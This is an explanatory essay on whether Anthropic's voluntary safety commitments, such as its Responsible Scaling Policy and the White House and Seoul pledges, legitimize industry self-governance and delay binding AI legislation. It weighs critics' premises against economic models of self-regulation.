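# Whether a responsible frontier lab legitimizes industry self-governance

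## Anthropic, voluntary commitments and binding rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is one of a few frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two others. Anthropic warns that such models could cause a catastrophe, and it has made a series of voluntary commitments about how it will handle the danger. These are public promises that no law obliges it to make or keep.

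Some critics argue that a lab which voluntarily behaves responsibly has the political side effect of legitimizing self-governance, in which companies set, check and enforce the rules on their own conduct. They mean that the lab makes self-governance look acceptable to officials who could otherwise impose binding rules, which are legal duties that someone outside the company can enforce with a penalty, an order or a lawsuit. How well this argument applies to Anthropic depends largely on what kind of company it is and what exactly it has promised.

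### The company

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been vice president of research. Amodei described the split in early 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that in 2019 and 2020 his group measured what researchers now call scaling laws, which describe how a fairly simple system improves at all kinds of cognitive tasks when it is given more data and computation. The group concluded that the technology would matter enormously to the economy and to national security. They did not think OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building it safely, so they left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei's account gives only one side of the disagreement, and he declined to go into the details.

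Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can, over time, appoint a majority of the board. On its *Transparency Hub*, a page about its safety practices, Anthropic describes the trust as insulation from short-term commercial pressure.

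That insulation now faces more pressure. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) put the company's market value at over $1.3 trillion and noted an unusual warning to investors in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Days before the sale, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the coming pressure for profit as a test of the company's founding commitment. The same pressure applies to every promise that costs Anthropic money and that only Anthropic can enforce.

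### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that people who think AI is dangerous can reduce the danger by building it carefully, because the size of the danger depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. He restated this theory in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In his account, a company at the frontier publishes its safety techniques, and others can adopt them. Its good practices attract talented people, so rivals copy the practices to compete. Its detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei calls this the Race to the Top, and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

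The mechanism Amodei describes most concretely is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the press.

The best-known test case is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy linking safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic published the first such policy and that the other companies all followed within a few months. That timing is right for OpenAI, which published a comparable document three months later, but Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta well over a year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR,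 a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published policies. By then, twenty had promised two governments that they would write one. Rivals did copy Anthropic, but many did so after officials had asked. Anthropic (2023) credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced the other companies and how much METR and the governments did.

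Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, which has more influence over the others, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record, including its mistakes, vindicates the strategy overall, though he is not a neutral judge. Anthropic's founding plan also included advocating for what he calls "appropriate societal guardrails", so he presents voluntary example and public rules as belonging together. A legislator could instead conclude that a law is less urgent if market forces really do pull the whole industry toward good practice.

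### From private policy to license

Rules for AI companies range from promises that a company makes about itself to permission that a government can refuse. They form a rough ladder:

1. A private policy, which one company writes for itself and publishes. The RSP is an example.
2. A joint industry pledge, in which several companies promise the same thing. In the Munich AI Elections Accord of February 2024, technology companies pledged to counter deceptive AI content in elections. It was one of eight voluntary frameworks that Anthropic (2024) listed as its own commitments.
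3. A pledge made to a government, such as the commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 or its accord with the industry in September 2026.
4. A transparency law, which requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents but does not set the level of safety they must reach. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the leading American case.
5. Mandatory testing. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and document the results. In the United States this is still a proposal: Amodei lists "testing and auditing" among five principles for a federal law.
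6. Licensing, under which a company may not train or release a model without official permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a federal licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Congress has not created one.

Outside enforcement begins with California's transparency law, under which the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework or fails to follow the one it has published. A pledge made to a president has no such backing. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that flagrantly broke a public promise might face a case, but it would concern the misleading statement. The commission has no general power to require a lab to test a model or to withhold one because it is dangerous.

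Since December 2025, Anthropic has kept separate documents for its legal obligations and its voluntary commitments, a distinction it explains on its *Transparency Hub*. The Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. The RSP remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

The ladder ranks rules by who can enforce them, not by how much they demand. The first version of the RSP committed Anthropic to stop training a model under certain conditions, while SB 53 requires nothing so drastic of anyone. Someone comparing the two texts could easily conclude that the voluntary rule was stricter.

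### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises. The most significant is to have people inside and outside the company attack each major new model to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to whether a model can copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated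 sound and images. The last two promises, to prioritize research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are so broad that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies faced no penalty for failing to meet the commitments. On the day they were announced, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of them called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

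Anthropic went further on its own two months later. Version 1.0 of its RSP, effective September 19, 2023, addressed catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on a scale such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, but these were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would show early signs of the ability to replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger security for the stored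 model and stricter conditions for its use.

Anthropic's central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. It would test a model every time the model's effective compute (roughly, the computation used to train it, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to set a warning level that a model would reach about a factor of six in effective compute before the danger point. A model that reached the warning level just after one test would then be tested again by the time its compute had grown fourfold, before it reached the danger point. The company also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

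All the mechanisms for holding Anthropic to this were internal. A designated member of staff would report each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, noting any failures. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, provided the company published the change before acting on it. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, most recently in a substantial rewrite in February 2026. The 2023 text describes some of the level 3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints", but Anthropic imposed them on itself, and nobody outside the company could order a pause or fine it for skipping one.

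Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, said the company would like all frontier developers to adopt policies like its RSP. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured commitments close to this from sixteen organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and two signatories from the United Arab Emirates. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), closely follows the logic of the RSP. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the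 company would not develop or deploy the model.

On paper, this is a stronger promise than anything in the White House text because it includes a condition for stopping. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". Signatories can also change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, and can withhold information that is too commercially sensitive. Like the 2023 text, this one contains no penalty for signatories that break their commitments.

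### Forestalling and federal preemption

The White House called its commitments from AI companies "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, welcomed the commitments on the same condition, writing in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research institute GovAI, was less certain, saying it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

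The "blocker" possibility is forestalling, which means preventing, delaying or weakening a law by acting voluntarily first. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes an exchange after the summit. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, given reports that three of four developers had yet to provide promised access for testing before release. The ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Critics have this kind of answer in mind, though a press office's reply is weak evidence of why a government did or did not legislate.

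Many economists and political scientists call this "preemption", as in "firms self-regulate to preempt legislation". American lawyers use the word to mean a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter, which the US Constitution allows because it makes federal law supreme. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Confusing the two meanings leads to mistakes because a company can do one without the other. It might publish a safety policy that reduces the pressure on Congress to legislate, while opposing any federal override of state law. Or it might lobby for a strict federal law to replace weaker state ones, which is federal preemption but the opposite of forestalling legislation.

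Preemption is also easier to document than forestalling, because anyone can read a federal statute, or a failed bill, and see which state laws it would displace. Successful forestalling produces no statute, so anyone who says it happened has to argue that a law would otherwise have passed.

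## The argument, premise by premise

A critic who believes that Anthropic has held back AI legislation has to explain how, in enough detail that other people can check each step. The argument comes down to four premises:

1. A respected lab's voluntary commitments make frontier AI look responsibly managed.
2. Policymakers draw that conclusion about the whole industry, and not only about the lab that made the commitments.
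3. The conclusion makes them less willing to support binding rules, or more willing to settle for weak ones.
4. The lab's own advocacy for law does not make up the loss.

The first three premises form a causal chain, which breaks if any one is false. The fourth compares two of Anthropic's effects, so someone could accept the first three and still think Anthropic does more to bring about regulation than to prevent it.

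### Who has made the argument

One of the clearest early statements came from Holden Karnofsky, a supporter of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had spent months helping with efforts to get companies to adopt RSPs, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he warned that governments "may refrain from regulation, or simply enshrine RSPs into regulation", when he thought they should do something more ambitious. He considered the risk fairly low and worth taking.

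Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that labs would push governments to adopt a weak version of responsible scaling policies. He thought policymakers would probably accept it because the details that separate a weak version from an ambitious one are hard to judge, and because the weak one promises safety without slowing progress. He wanted companies to rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in them that governments should not turn them into public policy.

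In a 2023 essay, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who were campaigning to stop the development of artificial general intelligence, wrote that they had already run into the problem. When they called for a halt, people answered that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They accused the industry of using responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to "safety-wash scaling". Their account is firsthand, but they are describing their opponents and do not say who gave them this answer.

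Hermle's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* gives the fullest account of the mechanism. It argues that even a company that cared only about profit would have reason to publish an RSP, because doing so "quells regulatory pressures" and frames the debate in the industry's favor. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused the labs more bluntly in an interview in Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026). He said the labs, "to some extent also Anthropic", had lobbied against rules by telling governments to "just trust us".

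None of the 2023 essays names a legislator who dropped or weakened a bill because of an RSP. Karnofsky and Campos thought this could happen, but it was too early for them to know whether it had.

### Where each premise is weakest

Premise 1 survives the objection that Anthropic frightens people, provided that those who hear its warnings also believe it knows what to do about them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complains that Amodei tells the public that its fears are fully justified. It quotes a June 2026 essay in which he wrote that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". It is strange to accuse someone who talks like this of making governments complacent, but people can fear a danger and still trust whoever is handling it. Bystanders who hear a bomb-disposal officer describe a device in terrifying detail may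 well conclude that they should leave it to the officer.

Premise 2 is less secure, because a careful lab can also make the others look bad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of RSPs, argued this in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that once a company has published its policy, outsiders can judge whether it is adequate and press for something better. On this view, a senator who has read Anthropic's policy is better able to ask why another company's is so much weaker.

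That depends on the senator noticing the difference, and the companies' documents look similar at a glance. During the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the policy writer Peter Wildeford counted new or updated safety frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Wildeford remarked in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that the companies all seemed to use different names for theirs. Joint pledges make the differences even harder to see, because careful and careless companies sign the same promises.

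Christiano also made the most serious objection to premise 3 by arguing that RSPs make regulation easier. They give governments information about existing practice that can justify a rule, and they give companies and evaluators experience with procedures that a regulator would need. They also spread the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. Wildeford adds a precedent from aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations and the government later built formal rules on them. Christiano accepted the critics' logic, saying he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. He also said he had mostly promoted them where the likely alternative was less action, so his conclusion may not apply where a strong bill is close to passing.

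Much of this disagreement is about time. A commenter replied to Campos that enacting RSPs now would make better rules easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating new opportunities to legislate. If that is right, a weak first law does little harm. Campos thought governments would have very little time to update their rules before the risks became severe. Wildeford, who is friendlier to voluntary commitments, shares some of that worry, because aviation had decades to move from custom to law and AI may not.

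A different objection to premise 3 is that the lack of federal rules has another cause. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that the Trump administration has been so focused on beating China that it has not seriously considered regulating the most powerful systems. An administration with that priority might not have regulated them even if no lab had made a promise.

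Against premise 4, Anthropic can point out that it asks for laws and funds advocacy for them. Fortune reported that when an interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." It also reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety regulation. The company's head of state policy told WIRED that the most powerful models now need stronger safety rules than transparency and self-reporting. All of this directly contradicts the reassuring message. Critics can reply that advocacy also influences how much legislators ask for. When a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was offering Congress a weak "template or anchor". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he took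 the draft as a sign of what Anthropic would settle for. If he is right, some of the lobbying that Anthropic counts in its favor should count against it.

### Existence, commitments and presence

Critics disagree about which feature of a responsible lab does the legitimizing, and each answer implies a different remedy.

The lab's existence alone may be enough to legitimize self-governance. If people who take catastrophe seriously choose to build frontier models, an official may infer that building them isn't very reckless. Hermle makes a related point that unusual corporate structures can lead the public to believe a company already serves the public interest. If so, the lab would have to stop building frontier models to avoid this effect, because rewording its safety policy would not change the inference.

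A second possibility is that the lab's commitments legitimize self-governance, as Campos thought. This version of the problem is the easiest to fix. Christiano granted that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name if it gave people a false sense of security, and Karnofsky thought supporters should say openly that regulation is necessary and should be stricter than companies' own rules.

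The third possibility is that the lab's presence in policymaking makes its own position look like the sensible middle. Leahy and Alfour complained that Amodei had used the RSP to portray a moratorium as an extreme position, and that ARC, the research group behind the framework, called its approach a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the draft bill. In this case, a lab could keep every promise and still do harm by making modest proposals at hearings, and to avoid that harm it would have to ask for more or stay away.

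### Whether a law passes, and how strict it is

Premise 3 covers both the chance that any law passes and the chance that a strict one does, and a responsible lab can raise the first while lowering the second. Suppose that without such a lab, a legislature has a 30% chance of passing a licensing law and otherwise passes nothing. With the lab, it has a 70% chance of passing a transparency law and a 5% chance of passing a licensing law. The lab's defenders can say that it helped because the chance of some law rose from 30% to 75%, while its critics can say that it did great damage because the chance of a strict law fell from 30% to 5%.

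Which side is right depends on how much protection the weaker law provides. If licensing is worth 10 units of safety and transparency is worth 2, the expected total falls from 3 to 1.9. If transparency is worth 4, the total rises to 3.3. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why counting the laws passed cannot settle the argument.

Karnofsky's reason for thinking the risk low fits this distinction. He argued that legislators will treat an industry standard as a minimum if there is strong political support for going beyond what companies want, and that without such support, an industry standard that includes conditions for pausing is a gain. But he treats political support as fixed before the lab acts, while according to premise 3, the lab's good behavior is one of the things that reduces it.

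### Other accusations against Anthropic

People often confuse legitimization with three other complaints, one of which is that Anthropic's safety claims are deceptive. The Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. These two can agree that Anthropic misleads people without agreeing that governments should regulate more. Heidy Khlaaf similarly said in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition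 in sector* that the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Unlike deception, legitimization doesn't require a misleading claim, only that officials draw a conclusion from what they see, even if everything they read is true.

The charge of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, is almost the reverse of the complaint about legitimization. Critics who make this charge, including the Washington Examiner's writer, say Anthropic wants government to do more because regulation would crush its competitors. Critics who worry about legitimization say government will do too little. Both could be right if Congress passed a weak law that happened to suit Anthropic, but neither complaint is evidence for the other.

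The third complaint is that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing in it. That could be true even if Anthropic had no influence on officials.

The difference matters most in arguments about motives. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), collects evidence that the heads of AI companies believe their own warnings. He shows, for example, that in 2013, when Amodei did not work in tech, he was already debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. This is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its products, but it doesn't refute the legitimization argument. It may even strengthen that argument, because officials have more reason to rely on a company they believe is sincere.

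Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the RSP shows how a sincere lab could cause the problem. It replaced the promise to stop unilaterally with roadmaps, risk reports and commitments that depend partly on what rivals do. The company reasoned that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* treats this as a serious argument, and concludes that governance can fail because good actors respond rationally to bad incentives. An official who decided in 2023 that the original promise made a law less urgent would have had neither the promise nor the law by March 2026, even if nobody had lied.

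### Three thought experiments

Suppose a careful lab publishes strict safeguards, keeps them, employs no lobbyists, and never speaks about policy. Officials could still point to it as proof that the industry manages well without them. Less careful companies would have every reason to encourage that idea, and the lab would never correct them. If this seems plausible, then Anthropic's activity in Washington is not the root of the problem, and withdrawing from politics could make things worse. The silent lab does have one advantage over Anthropic, because it cannot propose weak terms that become the starting point for a bill.

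If a lab lobbied for licensing but made no commitments of its own, nobody would find its conduct reassuring. But a senator would soon ask why it wasn't already doing what it wanted the law to require, and it could not show that the requirements were workable. If legislators would listen to such a lab less than they listen to Anthropic, then Anthropic's advocacy is persuasive partly because of its commitments. That complicates premise 4, because the same commitments would both reassure officials and strengthen the case for law.

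Finally, if there were no careful lab, legislators would see an industry that makes few promises, and might conclude that it is dangerous. They would still hear warnings from outside the companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. But legislators would have no working example of the safeguards they wanted to require, and every company could tell them that such safeguards were impossible. Wildeford thinks this kind of demonstration is crucial to codification (turning an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty). So a careful lab may hinder legislation if legislators are holding back because they doubt the danger, but they need one if they doubt that anything can be done about it.

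Without a careful lab, an early accident might also prompt regulation. Wildeford recalls the 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He doubts that AI regulation could develop this way, because the first disaster could be too large to learn from.

### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Observations in favor | Observations against |
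|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitments make frontier AI look well managed | People who read about a lab's commitments rate the technology as better controlled than people who do not | Readers become more worried, because the commitments describe catastrophes |
| 2. Policymakers generalize to the industry | Officials cite one lab's policy, or a joint pledge, as proof that "the industry" is acting | Officials use the careful lab to shame the others |
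| 3. Support for binding rules falls, or the rules get weaker | A legislator gives voluntary commitments as the reason for delaying a bill, or cuts a bill back to what companies already do | Similar bills pass sooner, or go further, where companies made commitments first; bills fail for unrelated reasons |
| 4. Advocacy does not make up the loss | A law stops at what the lab proposed although the votes existed for more | A bill that had stalled passes after the lab backs it, and swing voters cite that support |

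Premise 3 is the hardest to test, because the same event usually has several possible causes. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (June 2026) discusses a new federal program for reviewing AI models before release. Officials had earlier considered rules like those for approving medicines, but they settled on a voluntary program and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which pleased advocates of market-led development. Premise 3 predicts this kind of weakening, but the case supports the premise only if officials softened the plan because the labs seemed responsible. They may instead have wanted American companies to move fast.

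*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and found that voluntary lab commitments had the weakest institutional design, even though they are the arrangement in use for the most capable systems. Here too, it is unclear whether the commitments crowded out legislation or whether legislators would not have acted anyway.

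## How voluntary safety measures can hold back legislation

Since the 1990s, economists have studied how voluntary action by companies affects legislation, mostly in industries that pollute. In their models, people must spend time or money to get a law passed, and a company's good behavior changes how much they gain from doing so. The company usually behaves well to avoid the law. Anthropic says it wants laws, but campaigners and officials respond to what a company does, whatever its reasons, so most of these effects could occur without anyone intending them.

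### Reassurance

Voluntary measures can hold back legislation most simply by reassuring voters and politicians. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article on voluntary environmental programs by the economist Thomas Lyon in the magazine *Regulation*, argues that coordinated self-regulation can persuade people who know little about an industry, and have plenty of other things to worry about, that it has already solved its most urgent problems. Lyon's example is Responsible Care, a safety program that American chemical manufacturers created after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The manufacturers' own survey had found that Americans trusted them about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. A former president of their association later called the program "the industry's franchise to operate".

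Reassurance can make people think a problem is less serious even when it has not shrunk. If this were happening in AI, concern would fall and committees would turn to other subjects after companies announced commitments, without safety improving enough to explain the change.

### A smaller reward for campaigning

People who understand an industry well may also give up on a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this happens. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organize politically, which takes time and money. If they organize, they compete with the companies to influence the government's rule. If they don't, they get only the voluntary cuts. The companies foresee this and cut just enough pollution that organizing isn't worthwhile, as long as this costs them less than a political fight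 and the rule it would produce.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to its advocates, and a campaign that is certain to succeed costs them 30. If companies do nothing, the advocates gain 70 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth 50, the law would add only another 50, so the advocates would gain 20 by campaigning. Once the safeguards are worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is what the campaign costs, so the advocates would gain nothing by campaigning.

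Companies can do even less if the campaign might fail. With a 50% chance of success, the advocates expect only half of what the law would add, so voluntary safeguards worth 40 are enough to stop them. If the chance is 30% or lower, companies needn't do anything.

In the first case, the companies do less than the law would have required, yet the advocates are no worse off. They have 70 without a campaign, and would have had 100 minus 30 with one. Because the companies have saved money and nobody has paid for a political fight, the outcome counts as a gain in welfare in the model. The companies keep advocates out of politics by giving them much of what they want, whereas in ordinary competition an established company might keep a newcomer out of its market by making entry unprofitable. Lyon added in Regulation that the public is unlikely to be harmed, because citizens who find the voluntary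 measures inadequate can still use the resources they saved to press for a law.

The example also shows that this mechanism can do only limited harm, because advocates who judge the safeguards correctly never pass up a gain larger than the cost of campaigning. If a conscientious company provided safeguards worth 90, a campaign would be even less attractive, but the public would lose only 10 without one. If Anthropic's commitments have deprived the public of a lot of protection in this way, somebody must have miscalculated or left something out.

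### Why the welfare result may fail for catastrophic risks

Advocates can easily misjudge the value of voluntary safeguards when the harm is rare. They can measure chimney emissions, but nobody can directly observe how much a safety policy has reduced the chance of an event that has never happened. Three years without a disaster have a 94% probability if the annual risk is 2%, and a 99.7% probability if it is 0.1%, so a quiet period is weak evidence of which is true. If advocates believe the safeguards are worth 70 when they are worth 20, they will pass up a law that would have added 80 at a cost of 30, because they expect it to add only 30.

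The calculation also leaves out people who would suffer from a disaster but take no part in the campaign, such as foreigners, children and people who have never heard of the issue. Suppose the law is worth another 200 to them and the voluntary safeguards provide 70% of that. Suppose also that companies would spend 60 to comply with the law and 35 on the voluntary safeguards. All these numbers are invented.

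| | Law | Voluntary safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to advocates | 100 | 70 |
| Cost of the campaign | −30 | 0 |
| Cost to companies | −60 | −35 |
| **Total without outsiders** | **10** | **35** |
| Benefit to outsiders | 200 | 140 |
| **Total with outsiders** | **210** | **175** |

The law is the better outcome once outsiders are counted, but counting them doesn't change what the advocates themselves stand to gain or lose, so they still don't campaign for it. This objection is weaker if advocates care about strangers, as many people who campaign on AI risk do.

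Lyon's point that citizens can press for a law later depends on them finding out about a failure in time. That is a reasonable assumption for a polluted river, which people can clean up, but much less so for a disaster that kills thousands of people or more. The voluntary measures may also not last. A company that has installed a chimney filter will probably keep it, while Anthropic could remove its promise to pause by rewriting a document, and did so in February 2026. If the safeguards in the example fell from 70 to 40, campaigning would be worthwhile again, but the advocates would be starting late.

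### Delay while promises are tried

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models when companies regulate themselves, when activists boycott them, and when a regulator imposes a rule. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Writing and enforcing a rule is expensive, so a regulator has good reason to wait if it expects a company to fix a problem soon. Meanwhile, the company saves money for as long as it does nothing.

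Delaying a rule to save its administrative cost is worthwhile only if the expected loss during the delay is smaller than the saving. Suppose a rule costs $20 million to write and enforce, and each year without safeguards carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so it exceeds the saving after about ten weeks. Governments often give voluntary schemes much longer than that.

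Egorov and Harstad also found that who benefits from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, so activists benefit and companies lose. With one, companies regulate themselves to avoid public rules, and the possibility of settling things privately helps companies and hurts activists. They say their results are consistent with the United States having more activism and self-regulation and Europe having more public regulation.

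This suggests that the same safety policy could have different effects in different places. If the Trump administration never seriously considered regulating the most powerful AI systems, Anthropic's RSP had little federal regulation to delay during that time. California and the European Union were writing rules that could be delayed or weakened. Both passed laws, so voluntary measures could only have affected the timing or content of those laws. The clearest sign of delay would be an official who postponed a bill to give companies time to carry out their promises, then postponed it again when they hadn't.

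### Less effort from officials and fewer votes in the legislature

Voluntary measures can also give officials less reason to push for a law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who can make a law more likely by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, but who works only as hard as the expected gain justifies. Voluntary action narrows the gap between current practice and what the law would require, so the regulator has less to gain from the law and puts in less effort, which makes the law less likely.

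As an invented example, suppose the law is again worth 100 and, on the same scale, the regulator's effort is 25 for a 50% chance of passing it, 9 for a 30% chance, and 2.25 for a 15% chance. (The effort is 100 times the square of the probability.) Without voluntary action, the regulator's best choice is to aim for 50%. Voluntary safeguards worth 40 reduce this to 30%, and safeguards worth 70 reduce it to 15%. Yet the expected result after subtracting the effort rises from 25 to 49 and then to about 72, because the safeguards remain in place if the bill fails. So evidence that commitments made a law less likely would not, by itself, prove that they did harm.

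Fleckinger and Glachant got the opposite result when the regulator could negotiate a voluntary agreement before trying to legislate. A company that has already acted faces a weaker threat of legislation, so it can bargain for a softer agreement. It acts early only when doing so gets it a softer agreement, and the public ends up with less protection than if the company had waited. A regulator with little bargaining power would accept a soft agreement anyway, so the company doesn't need to act early.

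The sequence in AI looks somewhat similar, since the Seoul commitments came eight months after Anthropic's RSP and let each company set its own thresholds. But the comparison is loose, because neither the British nor the South Korean government had threatened the companies with a particular law if they refused. The result also depends on how regulators influence legislation. When Fleckinger and Glachant assumed that the regulator's effort affected how strict the law was rather than its chance of passing, self-regulation made no difference to welfare.

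A company can also do just enough to win over the legislators whose votes a bill needs. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) found that a company will regulate itself up to the edge of the "gridlock interval", the range of existing conditions that no bill can change because a legislator whose vote is needed prefers them to the alternative. Suppose that legislator thinks the right level of protection is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and current practice is at 20. A committee chair who wants 80 can pass a bill at 59, since 59 is slightly closer to 40 than 20 is. If the company voluntarily moves to 40 first, the legislator will oppose any further change, and the company avoids having to meet the stricter standard of 59.

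Baron also treats lobbying and self-regulation as substitutes. When activists make an issue more important to those legislators' constituents, lobbying becomes more expensive, and the company lobbies less and regulates itself more. Anthropic does not fit this pattern well, because it has made costly commitments while also lobbying for laws.

### Anchoring and dependence

Existing company policies are a convenient starting point for legislators writing a bill about an unfamiliar technology. A requirement that matches what the leading companies already do needs little defense, but anyone who wants a much stricter one has to explain why those companies are wrong, and few legislators know enough to do that. Anchoring a bill to company policies may help it pass, but it tends to make the bill weaker. Mowshowitz made this complaint about Anthropic's leaked draft bill.

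A bill that copies a company's wording is only weak evidence of anchoring, since its sponsors may have thought the wording was good or may have lacked the votes for anything stronger. The evidence would be better if legislators judged each proposed amendment by how far it departed from company practice when they could have judged it by how well it addressed the danger. It would be stronger still if legislators had been willing to support a stricter text before they saw the company's version.

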